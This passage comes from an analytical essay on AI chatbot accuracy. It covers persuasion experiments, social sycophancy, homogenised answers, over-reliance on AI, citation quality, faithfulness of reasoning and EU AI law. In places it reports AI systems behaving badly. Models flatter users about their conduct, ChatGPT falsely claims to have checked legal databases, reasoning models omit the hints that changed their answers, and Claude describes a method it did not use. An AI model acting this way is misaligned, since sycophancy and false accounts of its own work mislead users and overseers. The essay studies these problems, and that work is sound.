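Other testers have chosen similar criteria. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics* had experts in 15 countries assess eight chatbots for neutrality, accuracy, balance and tone. Which? scored answers to financial questions out of 100, with up to 20 marks each for accuracy, honesty, usefulness, clarity and ethical responsibility. Totals are easy to compare, but a clear, relevant, well-meant answer that was completely wrong could in principle score close to 80. Separate scores, like the EBU's, avoid that problem. All of these audits rely more on judgment than marking against an answer key does, and Liang's raters showed how little people may agree about whether a true statement is misleading.

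### Persuasion by facts

Choosing which facts to present can also change people's minds. Jones and Bergen distinguish rational persuasion, which uses open argument and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. A person who has been rationally persuaded understands why they changed their mind and can endorse the change. Jones and Bergen list selective use of facts among the cases where the line between the two is unclear. Everyone in court knows when a lawyer is presenting only one side's evidence, but a user who gets one-sided evidence from an assistant that seems neutral has no reason to look for the other side.

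In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, either with another person or with GPT-4. They recorded each participant's agreement with the proposition before and after the debate. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than when the opponent was a person without it.

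Li and colleagues wrongly report that participants were 81.2% more likely to change their views after debating GPT-4 than after debating a person. The 81.2% is an increase in odds, not probability. If 50% of people reached a certain level of agreement after debating a person, the odds would be 1 to 1. Raising them by 81.2% gives 1.812 to 1, so about 64% would reach that level with GPT-4. If only 20% reached it with a person, about 31% would with GPT-4. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in odds is also wide, from 26.0% to 160.7%.

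It is less clear that the personal information mattered. Without it, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which could easily have been due to chance. The original article reported a statistically significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the information, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) traced that result to a calculation error. The corrected P value is 0.07, so the experiment doesn't establish that tailoring its arguments made GPT-4 more persuasive.

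Li and colleagues also say that GPT-4 succeeded because of surface features of its language rather than factual depth. The experiment gives little support for this. Salvi and colleagues compared the texts and found that GPT-4 relied heavily on logical reasoning and factual knowledge, while people told more stories and appealed more to what they had in common with their opponent.

A much larger study had similar results. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about 707 political issues. They told the models to argue for a given position using one of eight randomly assigned strategies. They used language models, which they checked against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims.

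Telling a model to provide facts and evidence changed opinions the most, by 10.6 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 when the prompt just asked the model to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and tailoring messages to the individual had much smaller effects. Across the strategies, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. A month later, between 36 and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained.

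But the models were less accurate when they made more factual claims. When instructed to provide information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive conditions overall, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

The false claims don't seem to have made the model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. After adjusting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that false ones increased persuasion. The errors probably arise because a model asked for many facts soon runs out of facts it can state reliably. Removing them would be worthwhile but might leave most of the persuasive effect in place, because a one-sided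 case made entirely of true claims can be just as long.

Pursuing accuracy could do harm if it also makes models more persuasive, as Li and colleagues suggest it may. Among models that Hackenburg and colleagues had tuned in the same way, larger ones were both more accurate and more persuasive. But when the researchers trained models on successful conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 points with no significant change in persuasiveness. When they selected replies for persuasiveness, accuracy fell by 2.2 points. Developers can therefore improve accuracy without making a model more persuasive, although the two can rise together. The danger in these experiments came from instructing and training models to persuade.

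### Being told that you were right

Factual tests of sycophancy check whether a model agrees with a user's mistake. Cheng and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model approves of the user's conduct or character. A model can do this even while contradicting the user, for example by telling someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they didn't.

Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 models with people. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be at fault in all of them. According to the models, the poster was not at fault in 51% of them on average.

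Two experiments with 1,604 participants then tested the effects. In the first, people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic reply. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model the researchers had set to be sycophantic or not. The table shows how much higher or lower the sycophantic group's average ratings were than the non-sycophantic group's.

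| | Imagined quarrel | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair things | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |

In both experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The problem is therefore hard to fix by training on users' ratings, because that would reward the harmful replies.

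None of this requires the model to say anything false. The model is given one side of a quarrel and may describe that side fairly. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which suggests that omission was at least part of the cause. Checking replies against reference answers would help little, because there usually isn't one for who was right.

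The experiments compared only two kinds of AI advice, so they don't show whether a sycophantic chatbot is worse than no advice or than a loyal friend. They also measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. The Reddit verdicts come from strangers who had heard only one side, and Cheng and colleagues accept that these verdicts probably reflect American norms. Still, the randomised comparison is good evidence that flattering replies change how people judge their own behaviour, even after a single conversation.

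### Do language models make ideas more alike?

Beyond the harm to individual readers, Li and colleagues worry about what happens when millions of people get similar answers. In an early experiment, published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write short stories, some of them with ideas from an AI system. Judges rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but these stories were also more similar to one another.

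Different models also give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues used open-ended requests that have many good answers. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most replies were versions of "time is a river", and most of the others were versions of "time is a weaver". Switching to another company's model may therefore bring less variety than users expect.

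AI may reduce variety more for some groups than for others. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 118 people in India and the United States write about cultural subjects with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. Suzgun and colleagues found something similar in news. When chatbots answered questions in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and their answers were 79% accurate on average, compared with 89 to 91% in the other languages. The Hindi answers had both a narrower range of sources and lower accuracy, so a developer who added good Hindi sources would improve both.

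The same study found that different chatbots relied on noticeably different sets of sources for the same events, which is evidence against simple convergence. People who use different products may therefore get different versions of the news without knowing it. The answers may instead become similar when the model writes them. As *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* points out, a search engine ranks many sources, whereas a chatbot compresses them into one account and reconciles their disagreements. Two chatbots could draw on different newspapers and still each produce a single confident summary.

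The evidence suggests that models favour probable text, whether or not it is accurate, which makes it harder to blame any of this on accuracy. Li and colleagues cite the story experiment as a sign that accuracy holds models to statistically likely patterns and so suppresses originality. But no one in the experiment made the AI system more accurate, and a made-up story is neither accurate nor inaccurate. The metaphor "time is a river" is likewise common rather than correct.

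### Plural answers and false balance

Li and colleagues' case for more varied answers has a political part that doesn't depend on stories or metaphors. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Models have political leanings by default. Li and colleagues cite a comparison of 21 models from seven providers that found measurable differences in both economic and social views.
2. When many people use such models, the views that dominate the training data come to look like the views everyone holds. People who disagree speak up less, and the dominant views become more dominant still.
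3. Regulators who demand accuracy need a ground truth to measure it against, but in politics, history and ethics the truth is often contested.
4. Developers who want to avoid legal trouble will therefore keep their models close to mainstream opinion.
5. So rules that focus on accuracy may narrow public debate.

They add that people who get their information from chatbots have less reason to contribute to the shared sources that chatbots depend on, such as Wikipedia.

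The second and fourth steps are predictions, and Li and colleagues offer little direct evidence for either. They also accept that personalised answers could make users' views more varied while default answers make them more alike, and that the two effects might cancel out. The fourth step leaves out an easier way for a cautious developer to avoid trouble, which is to attribute contested claims to the people who make them. Saying "Economists disagree about this tax, and these are the main positions" is safer than taking a side. It is also more accurate, because presenting a live dispute as settled misrepresents it.

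Nothing is lost when people agree on a question that has a known answer. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", although the AI summaries above search results called for more caution. If every chatbot tells its users that an invented story is false, the users will hold more similar beliefs and be better informed.

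John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people who never hear a true opinion challenged come to hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it. That is a good argument for a chatbot to explain why a false story is false and what its supporters say, but it doesn't require the chatbot to leave the question open.

Forced balance can mislead. If nearly all the specialists in a field accept a conclusion and an answer gives one paragraph to each side, readers will reasonably infer that the specialists are divided. Every sentence may be true and correctly attributed, yet the overall impression is as false as if the answer had reported only five studies out of ten. Balance would also have been a poor remedy in one case from the EBU study. When asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot gave the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists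 had refuted it. Saying "the White House says this and critics disagree" would have been fairer, but it still wouldn't have told readers how the calculation was done, which anyone could check.

How many views an answer should include depends on what is in dispute, and one question can have a part that needs a single answer and another that needs several views. If someone asks whether a new sales tax is unfair, a chatbot should give the best estimate of the share of income that the tax takes from poor and rich households, because several opinions about those figures would confuse people. It should then set out the main views on fairness with the best reasons for each, since giving only one would falsely suggest that people agree.

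Li and colleagues argue that too much accuracy could damage useful social fictions. For example, they think a model that described equality only through measured gaps in income or education would obscure the ideal that the word stands for. But leaving out the ideal wouldn't make the description more accurate. "People should have equal rights" is a moral claim, so figures on inequality don't refute it, and an accurate answer can include both the ideal and the figures.

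Treating disputed questions fairly also has a practical benefit. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT, instructed not to invent evidence, tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics by arguing for the consensus view of academic economists. It was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. Taking sides on values may therefore make a chatbot less able to convince people of facts. Pretending that economists are divided when they aren't would not solve this, because people would then not learn what economists agree on.

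## Do people check accurate systems less, and do visible reasons help?

Users who check an answer can catch an invented trial or a missing warning before it does harm. Li and colleagues fear that more accurate systems will discourage checking, because users who see that a system is usually right will start to assume that each answer is right. Even an error rate of 0.1 or 0.2% could then be dangerous in law or medicine, because nobody would be looking for the errors. This is the accuracy paradox as it affects individual users. Unlike the claim that accuracy is not truth, it is a prediction about behaviour.

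### When fewer errors do more harm

Suppose a system gets a share e of its answers wrong and its users check a share v of all answers. If they check right and wrong answers equally often, and a check always exposes an error, the share of answers that are both wrong and unchecked is

e(1 − v)

Here is what could happen when two invented systems improve:

| | Wrong answers | Answers checked | Wrong and unchecked |
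|---|---|---|---|
| System A, before | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| System A, after | 1% | 5% | 0.95% |
| System B, before | 5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| System B, after | 2% | 10% | 1.8% |

With both systems, each remaining error becomes more dangerous because it is more likely to go unchecked. For A, that chance rises from 20% to 95%, but errors become so much rarer that its users are still better off. B's users, however, have more than three times as many unnoticed errors as before. Greater accuracy therefore leads to more unnoticed errors only if the unchecked share grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks.

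This effect is limited because the unchecked share can't exceed 100%. People who check 80% of answers leave 20% unchecked, so that share can grow at most fivefold. If a system removes more than four fifths of its errors, fewer will slip past them even if they stop checking. For people who seldom check, a smaller improvement is enough. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one survey in which fewer than one in three users verified AI-generated content, and another in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. If people check a third of answers, any improvement that removes more than a third of the errors must reduce the number that slip through. The paradox is mainly a risk for careful users, such as lawyers and fact-checkers who now check nearly everything.

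The formula doesn't account for people being able to check the most suspicious-looking answers first, which catches more errors for the same effort. It also doesn't account for the possibility that the errors left in a better system may be the ones that look least suspicious, which would make them harder to catch.

### What a sensible checker would do

Checking less is not always a mistake, since checking takes time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much of it is worthwhile. In the model, an AI draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, the chance that a worker still hasn't found it after V minutes is exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. An error that the worker finds costs R minutes to repair, and one that slips through costs c minutes later on. Another minute of checking pays for itself until

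q · exp(−V/κ) = κ/(c − R)

The left side is the share of drafts that still contain an unnoticed error. The right side doesn't include q, so as long as checking is worth the time, the worker leaves an error in the same share of drafts however good the system is. If an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and a missed error does damage equal to 600 minutes of work, that share is 5/590, or 0.85%. The worker should check for about 12 minutes if the system's error rate is 10%, and about 4 if it is 2%. The better system saves time but doesn't make the final work more accurate. Once the system's error rate falls below 0.85%, checking is no longer worth the time, and further improvements do reduce the errors that get through.

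So a worker who judges the system correctly gets neither the full benefit of its accuracy nor the harm that the paradox predicts. The exception is a worker who stops checking after finding one error, in which case the share that gets through rises slightly, from 0.60% to 0.84%, as the system's error rate falls from 30% to 2%. A large rise occurs only if the worker trusts the system too much. Someone who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value can let through ten times as many errors as a well-informed worker. Whether better systems do more harm therefore depends largely on whether people's trust grows faster than the systems' accuracy.

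Lijo tested how misplaced trust affects an AI reviewer, a Claude model that could look up each of nine figures in a financial brief. Of the drafts, 30% contained an error. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer missed no wrong figures. When they gave the rate as 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained an error after review. Adding a warning to treat the claimed rate as unverified hardly helped, because in 26 of 40 reviews the model called the 3% rate unverified and then checked nothing. This matters to companies that use one model to check another, but it is not evidence of how people behave.

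### Have experiments found the paradox?

According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), older studies of automation found that people who supervise machines monitor a system less as its failures become rarer. This finding doesn't show whether the total harm rises.

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports the experiment that comes closest to an answer. Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The right answers came from test scores in an international survey of adult skills. Three groups received AI recommendations of different quality, and each group knew roughly how accurate its recommendations were. The table gives estimates for the last 32 applicants, after a practice period with feedback.

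| AI recommendations | Followed | Seconds per applicant | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 72% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Over 99% accurate | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% accurate system spent much less time on each applicant than those with the 75% accurate system, and their decisions were no better. They did slightly worse on a 10-point score that also took account of how confident they were (p ≈ 0.05). The difference in right-or-wrong decisions could easily have been chance (p ≈ 0.5).

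These averages also allow a rough estimate of how many wrong recommendations the recruiters accepted. Let f be the share of recommendations they followed and a the share of their decisions that were correct. The difference f − a equals the AI mistakes they accepted minus the ones they rejected, and the AI's error rate e is the sum of the two. So the share of recommendations that were both wrong and accepted is

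(e + f − a)/2

That comes to about 7% for the 85% system and 1% for the 75% system. The better system's mistakes got through more often, as system B's did. But the 1% seems implausibly low, because it implies that recruiters spotted about 95% of the weaker system's mistakes, when recruiters without AI made the right decision only 72% of the time. Recruiters using the weaker system also rejected more of its correct recommendations, which is why the two groups made about the same number of wrong decisions overall.

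Dell'Acqua concludes that companies may sometimes want worse AI to keep their staff attentive, but the results only weakly support this. Recruiters given the 85% accurate system were right 74% of the time, so they would have done much better by always following it. The theory behind the advice assumes that people who make an effort always decide correctly, and these recruiters often didn't.

Newer experiments show that people accept many wrong answers from AI, but not what happens as errors become rare. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot that was secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and confidently give the tempting one to others. In the first study, participants who consulted it adopted its wrong answers about 80% of the time. People without the chatbot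 solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Those with the chatbot were also more confident, by 11.7 percentage points, although about half its answers were wrong. In a later study, participants still adopted wrong answers from the chatbot when they were paid for correct answers and given feedback after each puzzle.

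This is good evidence that people often don't think an AI answer through. But even this very unreliable chatbot raised the average score to about 51%. A more accurate chatbot would have raised it further unless people had also become much more willing to follow it, and they were already following most of its answers.

Trust may also rise more slowly than accuracy. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for a chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it worked. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively. If the tool had kept succeeding at the same rate, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Between five failures and one, bids therefore rose by 6 cents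 while the tool's value rose by 20. The second pattern requires trust to rise faster than accuracy, which didn't happen here. However, bids are only an indirect measure of whether people would check the tool's output.

Surveys conflict. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers for examples of how they used AI at work. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in themselves reported more. But *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) found no detectable link between trust in chatbots and how often people said they checked them (r = 0.01, 95% CI −0.15 to 0.17). Both surveys rely on self-reports and compare different people at one moment, whereas the paradox concerns what the same people do as their system improves.

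How much people check may depend more on their experience with errors than on their general trust. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), students who had seen several invented court cases rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. This fits the idea that people check less when errors become rare, but it could also be that students who check more find more invented cases.

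People can also trust AI too little. In quiz matches described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct AI advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right. Most of this research tests people for an hour or less. A proper test of the paradox would give people a chatbot for several months, lower its error rate without telling them, and count the wrong answers they acted on.

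### Must a trustworthy source give reasons?

If people can't check everything, they need a way to tell which sources to believe. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) considers five methods people use to judge claims they read online and argues that chatbots undermine all of them to some degree.

| Method | How it normally works | Why it fails for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | People believe a reputable source | A chatbot models language and has no separate grasp of the world, so it can't be an authority |
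| Style | Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics | A chatbot can imitate an expert in any field |
| Plausibility | People reject wild claims and may accept modest ones that someone sincerely makes | A chatbot states its guesses and its facts in the same way, so only the rejections are safe |
| Familiar questions | A source that is right about familiar things is probably right about nearby ones | A chatbot's knowledge can run out without warning |
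| Comparison | People believe what several sources agree on | Other chatbots add little, and anyone who consults better sources no longer needs the chatbot |

An example of the fourth problem is Magnus's finding that ChatGPT could explain a well-known argument about the role of values in science but not a little-known thesis related to it. It wrongly said that the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who had tested the chatbot on the well-known argument would have trusted its wrong answer about the thesis.

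Reliabilists can reply that people trust a thermometer even though it has no reputation for honesty, gives no reasons for its reading, and works in a way most of its owners couldn't explain. They still know the temperature, because the thermometer is reliable. Magnus accepts that people can reasonably believe machines in this way, such as when a shop's website lists a product as out of stock. But Magnus argues that a chatbot is different because it has no single rate of reliability. Its accuracy varies with the chatbot product, the topic and the wording of the question, and the company may change the model between visits.

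That is a good objection to trusting "chatbots" in general, but a reliabilist can ask about one version of a model on one kind of question. As Lijo points out, if testers check k answers and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/k. So 300 correct answers about ferry times, on questions drawn at random from those passengers ask, would support trusting the system's ferry times if a 1% error rate is acceptable. For a rate of 0.1%, testers would need 3,000. Neither result would apply to drug doses, and testers would have to start again with each new version.

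Ordinary users can't do this, but thermometer owners don't test their thermometers against a standard either. They rely on a manufacturer that did. Magnus ends with the rule that people shouldn't trust chatbots unless they have a reason they can explain clearly. A published test of the version they use, on the kind of question they ask, would be such a reason. A trustworthy source therefore doesn't have to give reasons for every answer, as long as somebody can give good reasons for relying on it. Reasons for particular answers can still help a user notice the rare wrong one, and anyone who wants to understand a subject needs them.

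Some of the five problems are also less serious than they were. Magnus's example comes from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023. A chatbot that searches the web can link to its sources, which users can judge by the familiar methods. If it finds better sources for them, they no longer have to choose between those sources and the chatbot. But this only works if the sources support what the chatbot claims.

### Do citations support the answers?

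Visible reasons often don't help. In 2023 two American lawyers were fined for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Magnus reports that when one of them asked ChatGPT to confirm that the decisions existed, it claimed to have checked legal databases it could not access. Invented sources are easy to catch because a search for the title finds nothing, but it is harder to catch a real source that doesn't support the claim, because somebody has to read it.

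The same year, Nelson Liu and colleagues had people audit four search chatbots for *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Answers that seemed more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations, so readers couldn't judge the citations by how good an answer seemed. Those systems are now very old, but sourcing was still the most common problem in the EBU's 2025 study. The large gap between Gemini and its competitors suggests that the quality of sourcing depends heavily on how a company builds its product.

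Good citations could be particularly valuable because they make checking quicker. In Lijo's model, the share of errors that gets through is κ/(c − R), so halving the time needed to find an error roughly halves that share, from 0.85% to 0.42% in the example above. Making the system more accurate has no such effect until it is accurate enough to go unchecked. A link to the exact paragraph may therefore protect a careful user more than a small gain in accuracy.

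Some experimental results support showing evidence on its own. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether statements were true with various kinds of AI help, and the researchers looked at cases in which the AI was unsure. When the AI's verdict was correct, people who saw only the evidence it had collected got 79.3% right, compared with 71.3% for people without this help. When the AI was wrong, the evidence did not reduce accuracy (64.0% with it, 61.5% without). Some other forms of help raised accuracy more when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong, so they brought no overall gain.

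### Do explanations help people spot mistakes?

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared people's confidence in language models' answers with the models' own confidence. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy and couldn't tell from the models' usual explanations which answers were likely to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

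In the quiz matches in *AI, Take the Wheel*, the features of an explanation that made people trust it were not the ones that best predicted whether the AI was right. Some of the 22 people who tried a fact-checking tool for *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) trusted the AI more when they could see its reasoning. Greater trust is an improvement only if the reasoning was good, and the tool had failed to flag a claim that nobody could verify from the data.

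Explanations work better when they make an answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance under this condition. A completed sudoku is an extreme case, since anyone can confirm it in a minute. But a reader who doesn't know a drug's trials can only judge whether an explanation of its safety sounds right.

Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer, for example by asking for their own decision first. This reduces over-reliance, according to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, but some methods work better than others. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts for people writing with AI. People who had to consider the AI's assumptions missed the fewest errors, while those who had to consider "what if" questions missed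 the most, even more than people who saw no prompt.

### Does a model's stated reasoning show how it reached an answer?

The reasoning that many current models write out before they answer can omit what influenced the answer, though readers naturally take it as a record of how the model reached its conclusion. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They put hints about the answer into test questions and looked at cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Later models may do better, but someone who reads only the reasoning cannot tell what it leaves out.

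Unfaithful reasoning, which doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, can still be useful. A reader can check each step of a written proof, and its validity doesn't depend on how the model found the answer. The same is true of an argument that cites good evidence for each claim. Faithfulness matters when the reader wants to know about the model rather than the answer, for instance whether it recommended a treatment because of the patient's symptoms or because the user seemed to want it. In the second case, a persuasive list of symptoms would hide the real cause.

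To find out what a model actually did, researchers have to look inside the network. Magnus describes an early success in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on records of Othello games and found that it had formed a representation of the state of the board. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. Their tracing method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

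By late 2026, researchers could use such tools to answer some narrow questions about a model, but not to fully explain how a large model produces an ordinary answer. Fu and colleagues, for example, found roughly where in a network a model forms its estimate of whether it can answer a question, but not why it rates one question as answerable and another as unanswerable.

### Is there a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability?

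Li and colleagues argue that more accurate systems are often less interpretable, meaning that it is harder for people to find out how and why they produced an output. They say a model's internal reasoning becomes harder to trace as the model grows. As further evidence, they say that OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1 model and reportedly warned users who asked to see it. They add that Claude reportedly made up plausible explanations of its own reasoning, and that researchers at Apple found that reasoning models failed at more complex problems, even with explicit instructions for solving them.

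None of the three shows a trade-off. OpenAI could have published o1's reasoning without making the model less accurate, so hiding it was a business decision. Claude's invented explanations show that its reasoning was hard to interpret, but not that its accuracy made it so, and a less accurate model might invent them too. The Apple result is about models getting things wrong, and a model that fails at complex problems and gives confusing reasons for its answers is, if anything, evidence that the two faults can occur together.

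The point about size is better, because developers have made models more accurate partly by making them larger, and a larger network has more parts to understand. But small language models also have millions or billions of weights that nobody can read, and many of these models are inaccurate too. Other ways of improving accuracy make a system easier to check. A search tool can supply both a missing fact and a link to its source, and a calculator can replace a guess with a sum that the user can repeat. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026, shows that a result can be certain and still almost impossible to understand, but a shorter, clearer proof would be just as correct.

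Interpretability research could also help users directly, without explaining any answer to them. If a system could flag its riskiest answers using internal signs of uncertainty like those Fu and colleagues found, people could focus their checks on those answers. Suppose the system flagged a fifth of its answers, and these contained 80% of the errors. Users who checked only the flagged answers would catch 80% of the errors, compared with 20% if they checked a random fifth. At an error rate of 2%, 0.4% of all answers would be both wrong and unchecked, instead of 1.6%.

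## What does the law now require of AI-generated statements?

Some false statements will get past users even if a system flags its riskiest answers. The law then determines whether anyone has to correct the statement, stop repeating it or pay for the damage. In the European Union, this is governed by several laws that cover different statements and take effect at different times.

| EU rule | Applies from | What it requires |
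|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | May 2018 | Accurate personal data |
| Digital Services Act | August 2023 | Risk assessments by the largest platforms and search engines |
| AI Act, Article 5 | February 2025 | No seriously harmful manipulation or deception |
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | August 2025 | Documentation of general-purpose models, and risk controls for the most powerful |
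| AI Act, Article 50 | August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| New Product Liability Directive | Products sold after 9 December 2026 | Compensation for injury and damage caused by defective products |
| AI Act, Article 15 | December 2027 or August 2028 | "Appropriate" accuracy in high-risk systems |

### What the AI Act requires

Article 15 is the only general accuracy rule in the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). It requires high-risk AI systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and how the company supplying it measured that accuracy. The article sets no minimum score. "High-risk" covers listed uses, such as marking exams, selecting job applicants and some police work, and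 AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices.

At the end of 2026, the AI Act doesn't yet require any system to be accurate. Article 15 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards were late and member states had not set up the authorities to enforce it. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

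Even once Article 15 starts to apply, it won't cover most of what people ask chatbots. Li and colleagues make this point well, citing summarising legal documents, evaluating CVs and advising on health as uses that the Act leaves unclassified. The CV example is wrong, because the Act lists evaluating job applicants as a high-risk use, and an employer who uses a general chatbot for this can take on the supplier's duties. A pregnant woman asking a general chatbot about a drug is a better example, because Article 15 doesn't cover the reply unless somebody sells the system for medical use.

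Under Article 53, companies that develop general-purpose models must document each model, explain its capabilities and limitations to businesses that build on it, and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Neither article requires a model's answers to be true. Li and colleagues point out that the code of practice for these duties lists weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as risks, but not hallucination.

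Article 50 deals with where a text came from. Companies must design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A false article complies with this rule if it is correctly labelled. Li and colleagues criticise notices such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" for protecting companies more than users. Article 50 doesn't require such notices, but they have helped companies in court.

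### Does the ban on manipulation require intent?

Article 5 of the EU AI Act could in principle apply to a statement that misleads people without being false. It bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if the technique has "the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

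Li and colleagues read the ban as covering manipulation only where it is "intentional, subliminal, and causes appreciable harm". They conclude that it misses sycophancy and slanted framing, which arise from how models generate text, not from anyone's plan. But subliminal techniques are only one of the three kinds the article lists, and a company does not have to intend the distortion, because the effect is enough.

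The word "purposefully" gives their reading some support, since it must add something to "manipulative". The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* take it to describe the technique, which must be designed to undermine people's free choices or objectively aim to do so, and which the system itself can deploy. The guidelines say that a model may learn such techniques from its training data, or because human raters reward manipulation with good ratings, whatever its developer intended. Sycophancy can arise in the second way. The guidelines also describe a well-being chatbot that its developer meant to support a healthy lifestyle but that exploits users' vulnerabilities and has the opposite effect. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so the EU's Court of Justice could still adopt a stricter reading, but both they and the Act's text count against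 Li and colleagues on intent.

Their practical conclusion is much stronger than their argument for it. Most misleading answers probably do fall outside the ban, because they don't cause significant harm. If a chatbot takes someone's side in a quarrel and they don't apologise as a result, they have been badly advised but would struggle to show significant harm. The European Commission also wants the ban interpreted narrowly and excludes lawful persuasion from it. In its view, a system that "incidentally" hallucinates may not count as deceptive, particularly if the company has told users about its limitations, has built in safeguards and doesn't offer it for sensitive uses such as health or elections.

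Nobody has tested these limits in practice. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reported a year after the ban took effect that no authority had announced any action under Article 5.

### The right to have personal data corrected

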